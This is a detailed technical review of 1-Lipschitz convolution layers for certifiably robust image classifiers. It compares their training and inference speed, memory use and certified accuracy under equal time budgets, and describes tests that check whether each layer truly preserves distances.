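| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 | 20 | 424 |
| LOT | 222 | 68 | 11 | – | 32 | – |
| BCOP | 127 | 125 | 94 | 24 | 57 | 300 |

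CPL and AOL complete about the same number of epochs at the smallest size, but at size L CPL completes more than twice as many, as expected from the operation counts. SLL is almost as fast as AOL at size L, although it applies two convolutions to AOL's one. The row sums that SLL and AOL both compute probably take up most of the time at that width.

Training time grew much more slowly than the operation count. From XS to L, the number of operations in a convolution rises 64-fold, but a CPL epoch takes only 4.3 times as long. Prach and colleagues saw the same with ordinary convolutions, whose training time rose at most in proportion to the width. They attribute this to parallel execution on the GPU and to the time also spent on activations and parameter updates. They give the same explanation for why SOC, which repeats its convolution five times in training, was only about three times slower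 than the ordinary network. The operation counts do predict the ratio between SOC and CPL well. SOC's five convolutions should take 2.5 times as long as CPL's two, and the measured ratio is between 2.3 and 2.6 at all four sizes.

BCOP is far slower than its operation count suggests. In the two example layers of the previous section it needed fewer operations than AOL, but its XS network took 6.6 times as long per epoch. Doubling the width from XS to S multiplies the operations on BCOP's weights by eight, yet the epoch became only about one second longer, so arithmetic can account for little of the 57-second epoch. A training step took about 0.3 seconds at both sizes, and most of that probably went into starting many small operations one after another. Prach and colleagues built on the original BCOP code, which uses nested loops.

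Cayley and LOT slow down most as the network widens. Cayley is faster than BCOP at size S but slower at M, where LOT needs almost 11 minutes per epoch. With ten Newton rounds, LOT performs 40 times as many multiply-adds on the weights as Cayley, but at size M it took only 6.4 times as long. Cayley has to invert matrices, which GPUs do less efficiently than the matrix products in LOT's iteration, and this probably narrows the gap in time.

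### Inference and memory on the A100

To measure inference speed, Prach and colleagues computed and stored everything that depends only on the weights, then timed the forward pass alone. As expected from the counts, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as an ordinary convolution, while CPL, SLL and SOC were slower. Cayley was about twice as fast as LOT because its code uses a Fourier transform for real numbers, while LOT's uses one for complex numbers. Prach and colleagues also sped up Cayley by adding a cache, because the original code repeated the time-consuming weight transformation even after training.

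With the cache, Cayley ran at the same speed as CPL. Based on the operation counts, it should have been much faster, because in the example layers it needs 1.1 billion multiply-adds on the input and CPL needs 19.3 billion. Prach and colleagues believe that the Winograd algorithm, which speeds up CPL's small kernels, explains the equal speeds. If CPL gets the full speedup of 2.5 times, and each of Cayley's complex multiplications counts as four real ones, the counts become 7.7 billion for CPL and 4.3 billion for Cayley. Cayley's Fourier transforms, which the counts leave out, may account for the remaining difference.

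Prach and colleagues measured memory with PyTorch's counter, which records the most memory that tensors occupied at any moment. This figure is close to the GPU's total memory need and includes the optimizer's data and the stored activations. For some layers, training memory roughly doubled whenever the width doubled, because the stored activations made up most of it. For BCOP, Cayley and LOT it grew faster, because the intermediate results of their weight transformations took up most of the memory. LOT's L network fitted into the 80 GB only with two Newton rounds instead of ten. This made its accuracy no longer comparable to that of the other layers, so Prach and colleagues left it out. At inference, only Cayley and LOT needed clearly more memory than an ordinary convolution, which agrees with the counts.

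### Larger images

The *Technical Appendix* also gives epoch counts for Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64-pixel images, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that Prach and colleagues cropped to 256×256. The L networks for these datasets add one or three blocks in front of the CIFAR network's five. The added blocks work at higher resolution with fewer channels. The next table gives each L network's epoch count as a share of CPL's.

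| Layer (size L) | CIFAR | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 43% | 54% | 87% |
| SLL | 41% | 51% | 95% |
| SOC | 40% | 43% | 45% |
| BCOP | 12% | 17% | 26% |
| Cayley | 9% | 13% | – |

AOL, SLL and BCOP become relatively faster as the images get larger, because their weight transformations take hardly longer than on CIFAR while the convolutions have more pixels to process. Nearly all the computation in both SOC and CPL is on the images, so their speed relative to each other barely changes. Cayley becomes relatively slightly faster on Tiny ImageNet because the additional block has so few channels. Its $s^2c^3$ term is half as large in that block as in the next one, while an ordinary convolution needs the same amount of computation in both.

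The Imagenette figures come from a different GPU, an A40 with 48 GB, and include image loading time, which made up a large part of the total. Loading takes equally long for every layer, so it makes their speeds look more alike. At size S, for example, AOL, CPL and SLL all completed between 134 and 136 epochs. However, the batches held only 64 images, so the layers repeated their weight transformations four times as often per image as on CIFAR.

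### A faster gradient for SOC

Some of SOC's training time comes from how its code computes gradients. Singla and Feizi, in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), found a cheaper approximation. Written for a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ and without the bias, SOC's output is

$$z = x + A\,u, \qquad u = x + \frac{Ax}{2!} + \frac{A^2x}{3!} + \cdots,$$

so the layer has already computed $u$ when it reaches its last multiplication by $A$. The exact gradient with respect to $A$ is a sum with one part for each multiplication. In a convolutional layer, each part requires products over all patches of the image. Singla and Feizi keep $u$ from the forward pass and the corresponding vector $v$ from the backward pass, and form the whole weight gradient from the products of these two. The parts they neglect have large denominators and are therefore small.

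The repeated convolutions remain in the forward pass and in the gradient with respect to the input. If a convolution, its input gradient and its weight gradient take equally long, the work for a layer with five repetitions falls from 15 units to 11, or 27 percent. Singla and Feizi measured savings both below and above this estimate on CIFAR-10 with a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. With 6 SOC layers, the time per epoch fell from 30.6 to 25.3 seconds, or 17 percent. With 26 layers it fell by 29 percent, and with 41 layers it fell from 156 to 106 seconds, or 32 percent. The saving exceeded 30 percent only with 36 or more layers. In networks with 15 to 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 changed by between −1.3 and +0.4 percentage points.

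The A100 figures probably do not include this improvement, because the *Technical Appendix* cites the original SOC paper's repository as the source of its code. The network there has 26 convolutions. A 29 percent saving would cut SOC's epoch time at size L from 94 to about 66 seconds, making it faster than AOL and SLL but still much slower than CPL. At the smaller sizes, the order would not change.

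### BRO against LOT and SOC

BRO appeared after the A100 comparison. Lai and colleagues timed it against SOC and LOT in the LipConvNet architecture, which earlier SOC and LOT networks also used. They varied the image size, kernel size and number of channels, kept the batch size at 512 and averaged over ten iterations. They ran most of their experiments on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory.

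BRO needed substantially less training time and memory than LOT, as expected, since it uses no Newton rounds. The advantage Lai and colleagues claim over SOC is in inference time. Their settings suit BRO well. In their LipConvNet experiments, the matrix $\theta$ has only an eighth as many columns as rows, which takes the least computation of the ratios they use. The large batch also spreads the computation for BRO's weight transformation over many images, while SOC's computation grows with each image added. They compare BRO only with orthogonal layers, so their results don't show whether it trains faster than CPL or AOL.

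### Faster code for BCOP

BCOP's position changes more than any other layer's. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* introduces **AOC** (adaptive orthogonal convolution), which builds kernels the same way as BCOP but has faster code and supports strides directly. Its developers timed it in a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer network, on 224×224-pixel images. The multiples in brackets are relative to the ordinary network with the same batch size.

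| Layer | Batch | Training time (ms) | Training memory (GB) | Inference time (ms) | Inference memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 128 | 137 | 4.7 | 50 | 1.4 |
| AOC | 128 | 239 (1.75×) | 5.3 | 53 | 1.4 |
| BCOP | 128 | 389 (2.85×) | 8.6 | 62 | 1.5 |
| Cayley | 128 | 584 (4.27×) | 19.0 | 247 | 2.0 |
| SOC | 128 | 664 (4.86×) | 12.8 | 429 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary convolution | 512 | 550 | 17.9 | 172 | 5.3 |
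| AOC | 512 | 622 (1.13×) | 18.6 | 176 | 5.4 |
| BCOP | 512 | 1,116 (2.03×) | 24.6 | 256 | 5.4 |

Even the original BCOP is faster than SOC here, whereas Prach and colleagues found it slower at every size and on every dataset. Large images are part of the reason, since SOC repeats its convolutions on every pixel while BCOP's work on the weights is the same at any resolution. Resolution can't fully explain the difference, because SOC was still faster on their 256×256 crops of Imagenette. But those batches held 64 images, half as many as the smallest batch here, so BCOP's weight transformation was shared among fewer images.

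SOC's training time is also close to five times the ordinary network's, compared with three times on CIFAR. The larger images probably leave less idle processor capacity for the repeated convolutions. Cayley's inference time matched CPL's on CIFAR, but on the larger images it is five times the ordinary network's. If the benchmark used Cayley's original code, without the cache, some of that time is spent repeating computations on the weights.

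AOC's extra time over the ordinary network hardly depends on batch size. It is 102 milliseconds with 128 images, 70 with 256 and 72 with 512. The ordinary training step takes longer with larger batches, so AOC's relative overhead falls from 75 to 13 percent. BCOP's extra time grows with the batch, from 252 to 566 milliseconds, so part of it must come from processing the images. It also grows at inference, from 12 milliseconds with 128 images to 84 with 512, even though a finished BCOP kernel should run as fast as an ordinary one. The likely cause is the strided layers, where BCOP rearranges pixels into channels and AOC does not.

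With 512 images, AOC's overhead is about an eighth of BCOP's, which matches the eightfold reduction reported for AOC. With 128 images, the reduction is only 2.5-fold. The percentage overheads would also be higher on small images. On the A100, a training step of CPL's XS network took less than 50 milliseconds on CIFAR, so another 70 milliseconds would more than double it. If AOC's overhead were similar on CIFAR, AOC would be much faster than BCOP but still slower than AOL and CPL.

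CPL was the fastest layer on the A100 at sizes M and L in the 2024 comparison, but none of these later measurements includes it. The order of the orthogonal layers is less certain, because BCOP's rank depends heavily on the code and the batch size, and SOC's on the gradient computation and the image resolution.

### Orthogonium

*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a PyTorch library that contains AOC and reworked versions of several other layers. It reports that training with AOC on ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, takes at most 1.13 times as long as training with an ordinary convolution. In the ResNet-34 measurements above, the ratio is 1.25 with 256 images per batch and falls to 1.13 only with 512.

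The library's version of SOC merges the exponential series into a single kernel once per training step, so the network doesn't repeat the convolutions for every image. It first normalizes the kernel with AOL's rescaling, which, according to Boissin and colleagues, reduces the series from six iterations to three or four. For a 3×3 convolution, the merged kernel is 7×7 or 9×9 and takes 49 or 81 multiplications per position and pair of channels, while applying the small kernel three or four times takes 27 or 36.

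According to Boissin and colleagues, the gain in speed is limited because existing convolution software works best with small kernels and large images. Memory use improves more because the original layer stores one intermediate result per image for every iteration, while the new one stores a single result. This leaves room for larger networks and batches.

The library also merges kernels to save memory in SLL. The original SLL layer cannot change the resolution or the number of channels, so Boissin and colleagues place an orthogonal convolution before it and a strided one after it. They fuse both with SLL's own kernels once per batch, so training does not have to store the activations between the separate convolutions.

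The library includes a version of AOL that repeats the rescaling several times. This brings the bound closer to the true spectral norm but requires more computation on the weights.

Sandwich stands to gain the most on large images, because its original convolutional form computes a Cayley transform at every spatial frequency. Boissin and colleagues propose building one AOC kernel with twice as many channels and splitting it into the two matrices the layer needs. The layer would then need no complex numbers or Fourier transforms, and the computation on its weights would no longer grow with image size. They expect this to make Sandwich practical at 224×224 pixels, but the layer was still under development when they described the library.

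## Training experiments with equal time budgets

A faster layer completes more training in the same time, which can raise its certified accuracy. To account for this, Prach and colleagues trained BCOP, Cayley, SOC, LOT, AOL, CPL and SLL for 2, 10 and 24 hours each, using the network they had timed on the A100. They left out ECO, another Fourier-based construction, because its code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers, and Sandwich, because its gradients almost vanished during training.

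### One network, loss and optimizer for all layers

The network has no skip connections or batch normalization. It pads the three colour channels with zeros to $w$ channels, applies a 1×1 convolution and continues with five blocks of five convolutions, each followed by MaxMin. Each block ends by dropping half its channels and turning each 2×2 patch of pixels into channels, which halves the image's height and width and doubles the number of channels. After the fifth block, a 32×32 image has a single position with $32w$ channels. A linear layer follows, and its first 10 or 100 outputs are the class scores. Padding and rearranging preserve lengths, and dropping channels can only shorten them, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Prach and colleagues gave every convolution as many output channels as input channels to make the results depend less on initialization.

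The width $w$ runs from 16 at size XS to 128 at size L. M networks have about 25 million parameters and L networks about 100 million. BCOP networks have fewer, because BCOP uses a third as many parameters for a 3×3 kernel. Names below combine layer type and size, so CPL-L is the L network with CPL layers.

The experiments use the loss that Prach and Lampert introduced with AOL, with a temperature of 0.25 and an offset of $2\sqrt2 \cdot 36/255 \approx 0.40$. A certificate at radius 36/255 needs a score gap of 0.20, so the offset used in training corresponds to twice that radius. Prach and colleagues say they added the factor of 2 to help the network generalize to new images.

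All networks used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate rose to a peak and then fell over the planned number of epochs. Because this schedule covers the whole run, getting a 24-hour result requires starting a new run rather than continuing a 10-hour one.

Prach and colleagues tuned two settings for each combination of layer, size and dataset: the peak learning rate and the weight decay, which slightly shrinks the parameters at every step. They trained 16 networks (12 on Imagenette) for two hours each, with random learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and random weight decays between about 0.000003 and 0.0003. They set aside a tenth of the training images, chose the pair of settings with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on those images, and reused it for the 10- and 24-hour runs. The equal time budgets exclude this tuning, although 16 runs take 32 hours, longer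 than the longest final run.

### Why the budget is in hours

Training every layer type for the same number of epochs would favour slow layers, because they would get more training time. At size L, 100 epochs on CIFAR take about one hour with CPL and almost twelve with Cayley.

Training every network until it stops improving would avoid the problem, but it would take too long. According to the *Technical Appendix*, the training loss of 1-Lipschitz networks falls only logarithmically with the number of epochs, so each further improvement of the same size multiplies the training time. Prach and colleagues also argue that all seven layers are about equally expressive and would reach comparable accuracy with enough training. They don't prove this, and it is doubtful for BCOP, which cannot represent every orthogonal convolution. If they are right, the experiment measures how much a network learns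 per hour rather than what it could eventually represent.

At the measured speeds, AOL-XS trains for about 10,000 epochs on CIFAR in 24 hours and LOT-M for 132.

### Certified accuracy after 24 hours

The table gives each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent, and the model size that achieved it. The LOT figure for Imagenette comes from Prach's doctoral thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025), which reprints the comparison.

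| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 (M) | 34.9 (M) | 21.2 (M) | 78.4 (M) |
| CPL | 65.2 (L) | 33.2 (M) | 20.3 (M) | 82.4 (M) |
| LOT | 64.6 (S) | 32.5 (S) | 21.9 (S) | 79.6 (S) |
| SLL | 62.8 (M) | 30.5 (S) | 18.8 (L) | 78.0 (M) |
| AOL | 61.5 (L) | 31.4 (M) | 21.0 (M) | 79.9 (M) |
| BCOP | 61.5 (L) | 31.2 (M) | 17.2 (M) | 80.1 (M) |
| Cayley | 61.1 (S) | 30.5 (S, M) | 19.5 (S) | 75.8 (S) |

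SOC has the highest certified accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. The best and worst layers are only 4 to 7 percentage points apart, although their epoch times on CIFAR differ by more than a factor of ten at some sizes. In the thesis, Prach concludes that methods that need very different amounts of memory and computing time reach "quite similar" certified accuracy.

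Some layers rank differently from one dataset to another. AOL is among the weaker layers on CIFAR-10 but third on Tiny ImageNet. SLL is fourth on CIFAR-10, shares last place on CIFAR-100 and is second to last on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Prach and colleagues suspect that SLL's performance depends on the number of classes. The Imagenette result doesn't fit this well, since SLL is also second to last there, with only ten classes.

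The order by clean accuracy is similar, except that Cayley ranks higher. On CIFAR-10, Cayley-M reaches a clean accuracy of 74.4 percent and AOL-L 73.7 percent, but AOL-L has slightly higher certified accuracy, at 61.5 percent against 61.0 percent. Prach and colleagues attribute the order of the layers mainly to how easily each can represent the identity map.

Several layers score differently here than in earlier papers. The *Technical Appendix* lists published CIFAR-10 results of 61.9 percent for SOC and 58.2 percent for BCOP, and both score 3 to 4 points higher in the shared network. AOL and SLL score lower than their published 64.0 and 65.8 percent, which came from networks with 136 and 236 million parameters. Short training does not obviously explain the lower scores, because AOL-L and SLL-L trained for almost 1,000 epochs, as many as Araujo and colleagues used for SLL. The shared architecture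 may suit some layers better than others.

Small differences between two layers can also reverse from one study to another. Meunier and colleagues reported 64.4 percent for their largest CPL network and 62.7 percent for their reproduction of a 20-layer SOC network, but SOC leads by 1.1 points here. Trockman and Kolter reported 59.16 percent for Cayley and 58.29 percent for BCOP, whereas here BCOP leads by 0.4 points.

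### How training time changes the order

CPL leads on CIFAR-10 after two hours of training, but SOC is ahead of CPL after ten hours. The next table again gives the best size for each layer and budget.

| Layer | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3 (M) | 66.0 (M) | 66.3 (M) |
| CPL | 61.6 (M) | 64.7 (M) | 65.2 (L) |
| LOT | 59.6 (XS) | 62.7 (XS) | 64.6 (S) |
| SLL | 59.8 (S) | 61.5 (M) | 62.8 (M) |
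| AOL | 57.9 (S) | 61.0 (S) | 61.5 (L) |
| BCOP | 57.9 (M) | 59.9 (M) | 61.5 (L) |
| Cayley | 58.1 (S) | 60.2 (M) | 61.1 (S) |

The ranking of layer types changes little with the time budget if each layer can use the network size that suits the budget, but it can change substantially at a fixed size. On CIFAR-10, SLL-L reaches 38.9 percent certified accuracy after two hours, the lowest of all networks, and 62.3 percent after 24 hours, ahead of AOL-L, BCOP-L and Cayley-L. SOC-L rises from 46.2 to 65.4 percent. Both networks complete fewer than 80 epochs in two hours, which is too few for networks with 100 million parameters.

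This is also why M so often beats L. Prach and colleagues report both sizes for 23 combinations of layer and dataset. After 24 hours, M has the higher certified accuracy in 19 of them, though by one point or less in 10 of those. On CIFAR-10, M's average lead is 9.3 points after two hours and 0.1 points after 24. Between 10 and 24 hours, SOC-L gained 4.6 points and SOC-M gained 0.3. With a few more days of training, L would probably win for most layers, so the experiment doesn't show that 25 million parameters are enough.

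These gains also indicate how much a faster implementation could change the results, since going from 10 to 24 hours has the same effect as making a layer 2.4 times faster. For the M networks on CIFAR-10, the extra time adds between 0.3 and 1.3 points for every layer except LOT, which gains 4.0. BCOP's newer code would therefore probably not move it past CPL on this dataset. LOT would benefit most from a speedup, because LOT-M is the least trained network in the comparison.

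Certified accuracy depends on more than training speed. CPL-XS and AOL-XS complete practically the same number of epochs in 24 hours, but CPL-XS reaches 62.5 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AOL-XS 59.1 percent. LOT-XS completes only about a quarter as many epochs as either and reaches 63.4 percent. Among the XS networks, LOT ranks first on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so it is a strong candidate for small networks. It loses this advantage in larger networks because its Newton iterations take up too much of the training time.

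### Larger images

Training time matters most on Imagenette, whose images are 256×256 pixels. BCOP-M reaches a certified accuracy of 15.6 percent after two hours, 71.3 after ten and 80.1 after 24. Even when each layer type is compared at its best model size, BCOP is last at the first two budgets, and it is second at the third. CPL-M reaches 73.5 percent after two hours and 82.4 after 24. Between 10 and 24 hours, BCOP-M gains 8.8 points and CPL-M gains 2.1, so the ranking might still change with longer training. Faster code would help BCOP much more here than on CIFAR.

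SOC drops to fifth place on Imagenette. Prach and colleagues attribute this to its repeated convolutions, which take longer on larger images, while the kernel computations in CPL, AOL and BCOP hardly grow. The epoch counts support this explanation only partly. SOC-M completed 39 percent as many epochs as CPL-M on CIFAR and still scored higher, but on Imagenette it completed 63 percent as many and scored four points lower, so its relative speed cannot explain its fall. SOC-M was still improving quickly, from 72.2 percent after ten hours to 78.4 percent after 24, so it may need more epochs in this deeper network.

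Prach's thesis adds a result for LOT that weakens the explanation further. LOT-S rises from 55.7 percent after two hours to 75.6 after ten and 79.6 after 24. Among the S networks, only CPL does better, with 80.8 percent. The thesis lists LOT among the layers whose computations don't depend on image resolution, but LOT's work on the weights grows with the number of pixels. LOT-S completed 33 epochs in two hours, while CPL-S completed 136.

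Apart from this result, the thesis reports the same certified accuracies as the 2024 paper. It also corrects the description of LOT's iteration, where the paper named the wrong one of the two matrices as converging to the inverse square root. The captions of the result tables in the *Technical Appendix* misprint the radius 36/255 as 36/355.

### Smaller kernels

A 1×1 kernel has a ninth of the weights of a 3×3 kernel and takes less time per epoch, so more epochs fit in the same time budget. Prach and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1×1 kernels throughout to test whether the additional epochs make up for the lost parameters. They kept the same budgets and searched again for the learning rate and weight decay.

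The 1×1 kernel was worse than the larger one in almost every case. After 24 hours of training, the best CPL network reached 61.1 percent with the 1×1 kernel and 65.2 with the larger one, while the best SOC network reached 55.9 and 66.3. With 1×1 kernels, a network can combine information from neighbouring pixels only after it has rearranged patches into channels. This probably hurts SOC most because its repeated 3×3 convolutions otherwise let a single layer combine pixels from a wide area.

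The only exceptions were SLL-L and SOC-L with two hours of training. SLL-L scored 48.7 percent with 1×1 kernels and 38.9 percent with 3×3 kernels, while SOC-L scored 48.5 and 46.2 percent. In both cases a smaller network or a longer run would have done much better, and Prach and colleagues advise against reducing the kernel size.

This test also included networks that apply the Björck–Bowie iteration directly to the weights. That is enough to make a 1×1 convolution orthogonal, because such a convolution multiplies the channels at every pixel by the same matrix. The best of these networks reached a certified accuracy of 56.8 percent, slightly higher than the 56.1 percent of the best 1×1 BCOP network.

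### Failed runs

Long CPL runs sometimes failed because a weight update produced NaN ("not a number"), the value stored for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. When this happened, Prach and colleagues trained again with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights. The small CPL network on CIFAR-100 has no usable result for either the 10-hour or the 24-hour training budget. In the full tables, its clean accuracy is 1 percent, no better than guessing among 100 classes, and its certified accuracy is zero.

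This failure did not appear in the two-hour runs, where the same network had the highest certified accuracy of any network on CIFAR-100, 29.8 percent. Its learning rate was about 0.09, close to the top of the search range. Prach and colleagues describe CPL as sensitive to initialization. The CPL paper didn't specify an initialization, so they used the one from SLL.

SLL also had numerical problems. Its original code could divide by numbers close to zero when it rescaled the weights, so Prach and colleagues added a constant of 0.000001. No SLL network with 3×3 kernels failed after this change. In the 1×1 test, however, three of the four SLL networks and two of the four CPL networks had a certified accuracy of zero after 24 hours.

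BCOP-L failed differently on Imagenette. Its clean and certified accuracy are both 9.8 percent at all three budgets, the score of a network that assigns every image to the same class. A constant prediction is perfectly robust, so every correct answer is also certified. The search had selected a learning rate of 0.07 for this network, compared with 0.0009 for BCOP-S and 0.002 for BCOP-M. BCOP-L completes only 16 epochs in two hours, and probably none of the 12 search runs had learned anything by then, which would have made the choice among them arbitrary.

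The tables don't show how often CPL failed before a new seed succeeded. Failed runs also take training time, so a fixed budget of 24 hours makes CPL look somewhat better than it is in practice.

### Which layer Prach and colleagues recommend

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for its overall balance of accuracy, time and memory, and consider it the most promising layer for high-resolution images. They suggest SOC if large computing resources are available and neither training nor inference has to be fast. If inference time is crucial, they suggest AOL or BCOP, which run as fast as an ordinary convolution after training.

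They base this on scores from 1 to 5 for clean accuracy, certified accuracy, and time and memory in training and at inference. Prach and colleagues explain the accuracy scores in the 2023 version of the paper, which did not yet include Imagenette. For each dataset, they ranked all networks of all sizes and counted how often each layer came first, in the top three and in the top ten. By certified accuracy, these counts add up to 16 for SOC, 11 for CPL, 8 for LOT, 5 for AOL, 1 each for SLL and BCOP, and 0 for Cayley. This method favors layers that work well at many sizes, which puts LOT at a disadvantage because it has no L network. A user who needs only one network may not care about the other sizes.

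CPL's advantage over SOC in training time is smaller than the recommendation suggests. SOC-M has higher certified accuracy after ten hours than any CPL network has after 24, with 66.0 against 65.2 percent on CIFAR-10, 33.5 against 33.2 on CIFAR-100 and 20.4 against 20.3 on Tiny ImageNet. The last two differences are too small to mean much, but with a budget of ten hours or more, SOC needs no more training time than CPL to reach the same accuracy on these datasets. CPL is better after two hours of training and on Imagenette, and it also runs inference faster and uses less memory.

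The advice to use AOL or BCOP for fast inference assumes networks of equal size. On CIFAR-10, CPL-XS certifies 62.5 percent of the test images, more than AOL-L or BCOP-L. A CPL layer needs two convolutions, but each takes 1/64 as many operations at size XS as at size L, so CPL-XS needs far less computation than AOL-L. On Imagenette, CPL-S certifies only about one percentage point more than the best AOL and BCOP networks. AOL is the better choice on Tiny ImageNet, where AOL-M certifies more than any CPL network.

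AOL is a safer choice than BCOP. Their best scores differ by at most 0.2 points on three datasets, but AOL leads by 3.8 points on Tiny ImageNet and takes much less time to train.

### Limits of the design

Prach and colleagues chose the offset, the learning rate and the weight decay for a radius of 36/255, and they report certified accuracy only at this radius. The layers could rank differently at larger radii. In the published results collected in the *Technical Appendix*, the largest SLL network is 1.4 points ahead of the largest CPL network at 36/255 and 18.3 points ahead at 108/255 (51.3 against 33.0 percent). The two networks were trained with different losses, so the layers may not be the cause of the larger gap, but a comparison at a single radius cannot determine whether they are.

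The same radius also allows a smaller change per value on larger images. Spread evenly over a 256×256 colour image, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by about 0.08 of an intensity level, an eighth of the change on CIFAR. Certified accuracy on Imagenette is therefore close to clean accuracy. CPL-M reaches 82.4 percent certified and 86.5 percent clean accuracy there, while SOC-M reaches 66.3 and 76.9 percent on CIFAR-10. The Imagenette ranking mostly reflects how well the networks classify unperturbed images.

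Reusing settings from two-hour runs is a problem mainly for slow layers. Prach and colleagues chose the learning rate of LOT-M on CIFAR from 11-epoch runs and then used it for 132 epochs. The best learning rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one, and may even be unusable, as the failure of CPL-S on CIFAR-100 shows.

Sixteen random runs are also few for finding a good learning rate. On CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, the selected learning rate was 0.05 or higher in 27 of the 36 CPL, SLL and SOC networks. The search sampled learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, where the interval from 0.05 to 0.1 covers a tenth of the range, so there is an 18 percent chance that none of the 16 runs falls in that interval. This may have happened to SOC-S on CIFAR-10. Its learning rate was 0.02, and its certified accuracy after two hours was 53.2 percent, lower than that of both the smaller SOC-XS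 and the larger SOC-M, whose learning rates were 0.05 and 0.07. For several networks, the selected learning rate was at or near the upper limit of 0.1, so the best value may lie above the range.

The networks differ in width but not in depth. According to the operation counts, extra width increases the computation by a larger factor for AOL, SLL, BCOP, Cayley and LOT than for CPL and SOC, whereas doubling the depth would double it for every layer type. Enlarging only the width therefore favours CPL and SOC, the two leaders on CIFAR-10. This can't be the whole reason for their lead over AOL, BCOP and Cayley, because both are also ahead of these three at size XS.

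Prach and colleagues list depth, batch size, initialization, the optimizer and stronger data augmentation among the factors they did not test. They expect larger batches to help layers with computationally intensive weight transformations, if there is enough memory. They also suggest using one layer type in the early, high-resolution part of a network and another in the later part, which has more channels.

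Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions repeating runs with different seeds, except for the CPL runs that had failed, and no table gives an average or a spread. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about half a point even for a fixed network. Variation between training runs adds to this, and the tables suggest that it can be larger. CPL-S on CIFAR-10 scored 61.1 percent after two hours, 61.1 after ten and 64.2 after 24, while CPL-XS and CPL-M both gained more than three points between two and ten hours, so the 10-hour CPL-S run was probably unlucky. SOC's lead of 1.1 points over CPL on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, but its lead of about five points over AOL, BCOP and Cayley is harder to explain that way, especially as SOC also beats all three on CIFAR-100.

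*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), a later comparison, used significance tests. It ranks six methods by their average position over 121 test problems, a number inferred from the test's degrees of freedom. With that many problems, a difference between two average ranks is significant if it is at least 0.685. Sandwich came first in clean accuracy with an average rank of 2.02, narrowly but significantly ahead of the new layer LDLT-R at 2.72. AOL was last in both clean and certified accuracy, significantly behind all five other methods. The equal-budget experiment has only four datasets and one run per entry, so it cannot support a test of this kind.

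None of the seven layers is an ordinary convolution divided by its spectral norm, and none of the networks bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, as GloRo does. CPL uses the power method, but within a layer that has its own skip connection and activation. This is a considerable gap, because one of the highest published scores in the *Technical Appendix*, 70.1 percent on CIFAR-10, comes from LiResNet, a GloRo network with 49 million parameters. LiResNet also trained on images from a diffusion model and wasn't run under the same conditions as the seven layers, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization.

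## Tests of whether the compared layers are really 1-Lipschitz

The certified accuracies in the previous section are valid only if no layer enlarges distances. If a network's true Lipschitz constant is $L > 1$, dividing the score gap by $\sqrt2$ instead of $L\sqrt2$ overstates the radius. Small errors can compound across layers. If each of the 26 convolutions in the network of Prach and colleagues stretched some inputs by 1 percent, the network's constant could be as high as $1.01^{26} \approx 1.30$. An image with a score gap of 0.5 would then have a provable radius of 0.273 instead of 0.354, and would no longer count as certified at $72/255 \approx 0.282$.

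An error that lets a layer enlarge distances also favours that layer in the comparison. Doubling all class scores doubles the gaps between them without changing any prediction, and the training loss rewards large gaps. The faulty layer is therefore likely to rank higher, and its certified accuracy cannot be used to compare it with the others.

### The batch-variance test

The *Technical Appendix* describes a simple test that works for any layer, linear or not. Take a batch of $b$ images, let $a_1, \dots, a_b$ be the outputs of one layer and $\mu$ their mean, and define the batch variance as

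$$V = \frac1b \sum_{i=1}^b \|a_i - \mu\|^2 .$$

Let $f$ be the next layer, $\mu'$ the mean of its outputs and $V'$ their variance. If $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, then

$$V' = \frac1b \sum_i \|f(a_i) - \mu'\|^2 \;\le\; \frac1b \sum_i \|f(a_i) - f(\mu)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac1b \sum_i \|a_i - \mu\|^2 = V .$$

The first inequality holds because the mean of the outputs minimizes the total squared distance to them, so replacing it with $f(\mu)$ cannot make the sum smaller. The second applies the 1-Lipschitz property to each pair $a_i$ and $\mu$. The variance of a batch therefore cannot grow from one layer to the next, and any increase beyond rounding error proves that the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. The cause may be a wrong formula, a numerical problem or a programming error.

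The test can miss violations because it measures an average over the batch, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the direction the layer stretches most. Suppose a layer doubles one of six channels and halves the other five. If the batch varies equally in all six, the variance falls to $(4 + 5 \cdot 0.25)/6 = 0.875$ of its previous value, even though the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2.

Prach and colleagues therefore also ran the power method on every linear layer after training. The method's estimate of the spectral norm never exceeds the factor by which the layer stretches some actual vector, so an estimate clearly above 1 proves a violation. Because the method underestimates the norm, an estimate of 1 or less does not prove that the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

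### Why the comparison leaves out ECO

ECO (explicitly constructed orthogonal convolutions) failed both tests. ECO computes its constrained weights in the Fourier domain, as Cayley and LOT do, but then transforms them back into a kernel and applies an ordinary convolution. Prach and colleagues trained an S network with the ECO developers' published code. On CIFAR-10, the batch variance increased between layers, and some layers had a Lipschitz constant other than 1 when measured with the power method.

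They limit this finding to the published implementation, with the qualifier "at least with our architecture". The finding does not show that ECO's mathematical construction or the results in the ECO paper are wrong. They also left out two methods that use the Lipschitz constraint only during training, because these do not guarantee that the finished layers are 1-Lipschitz.

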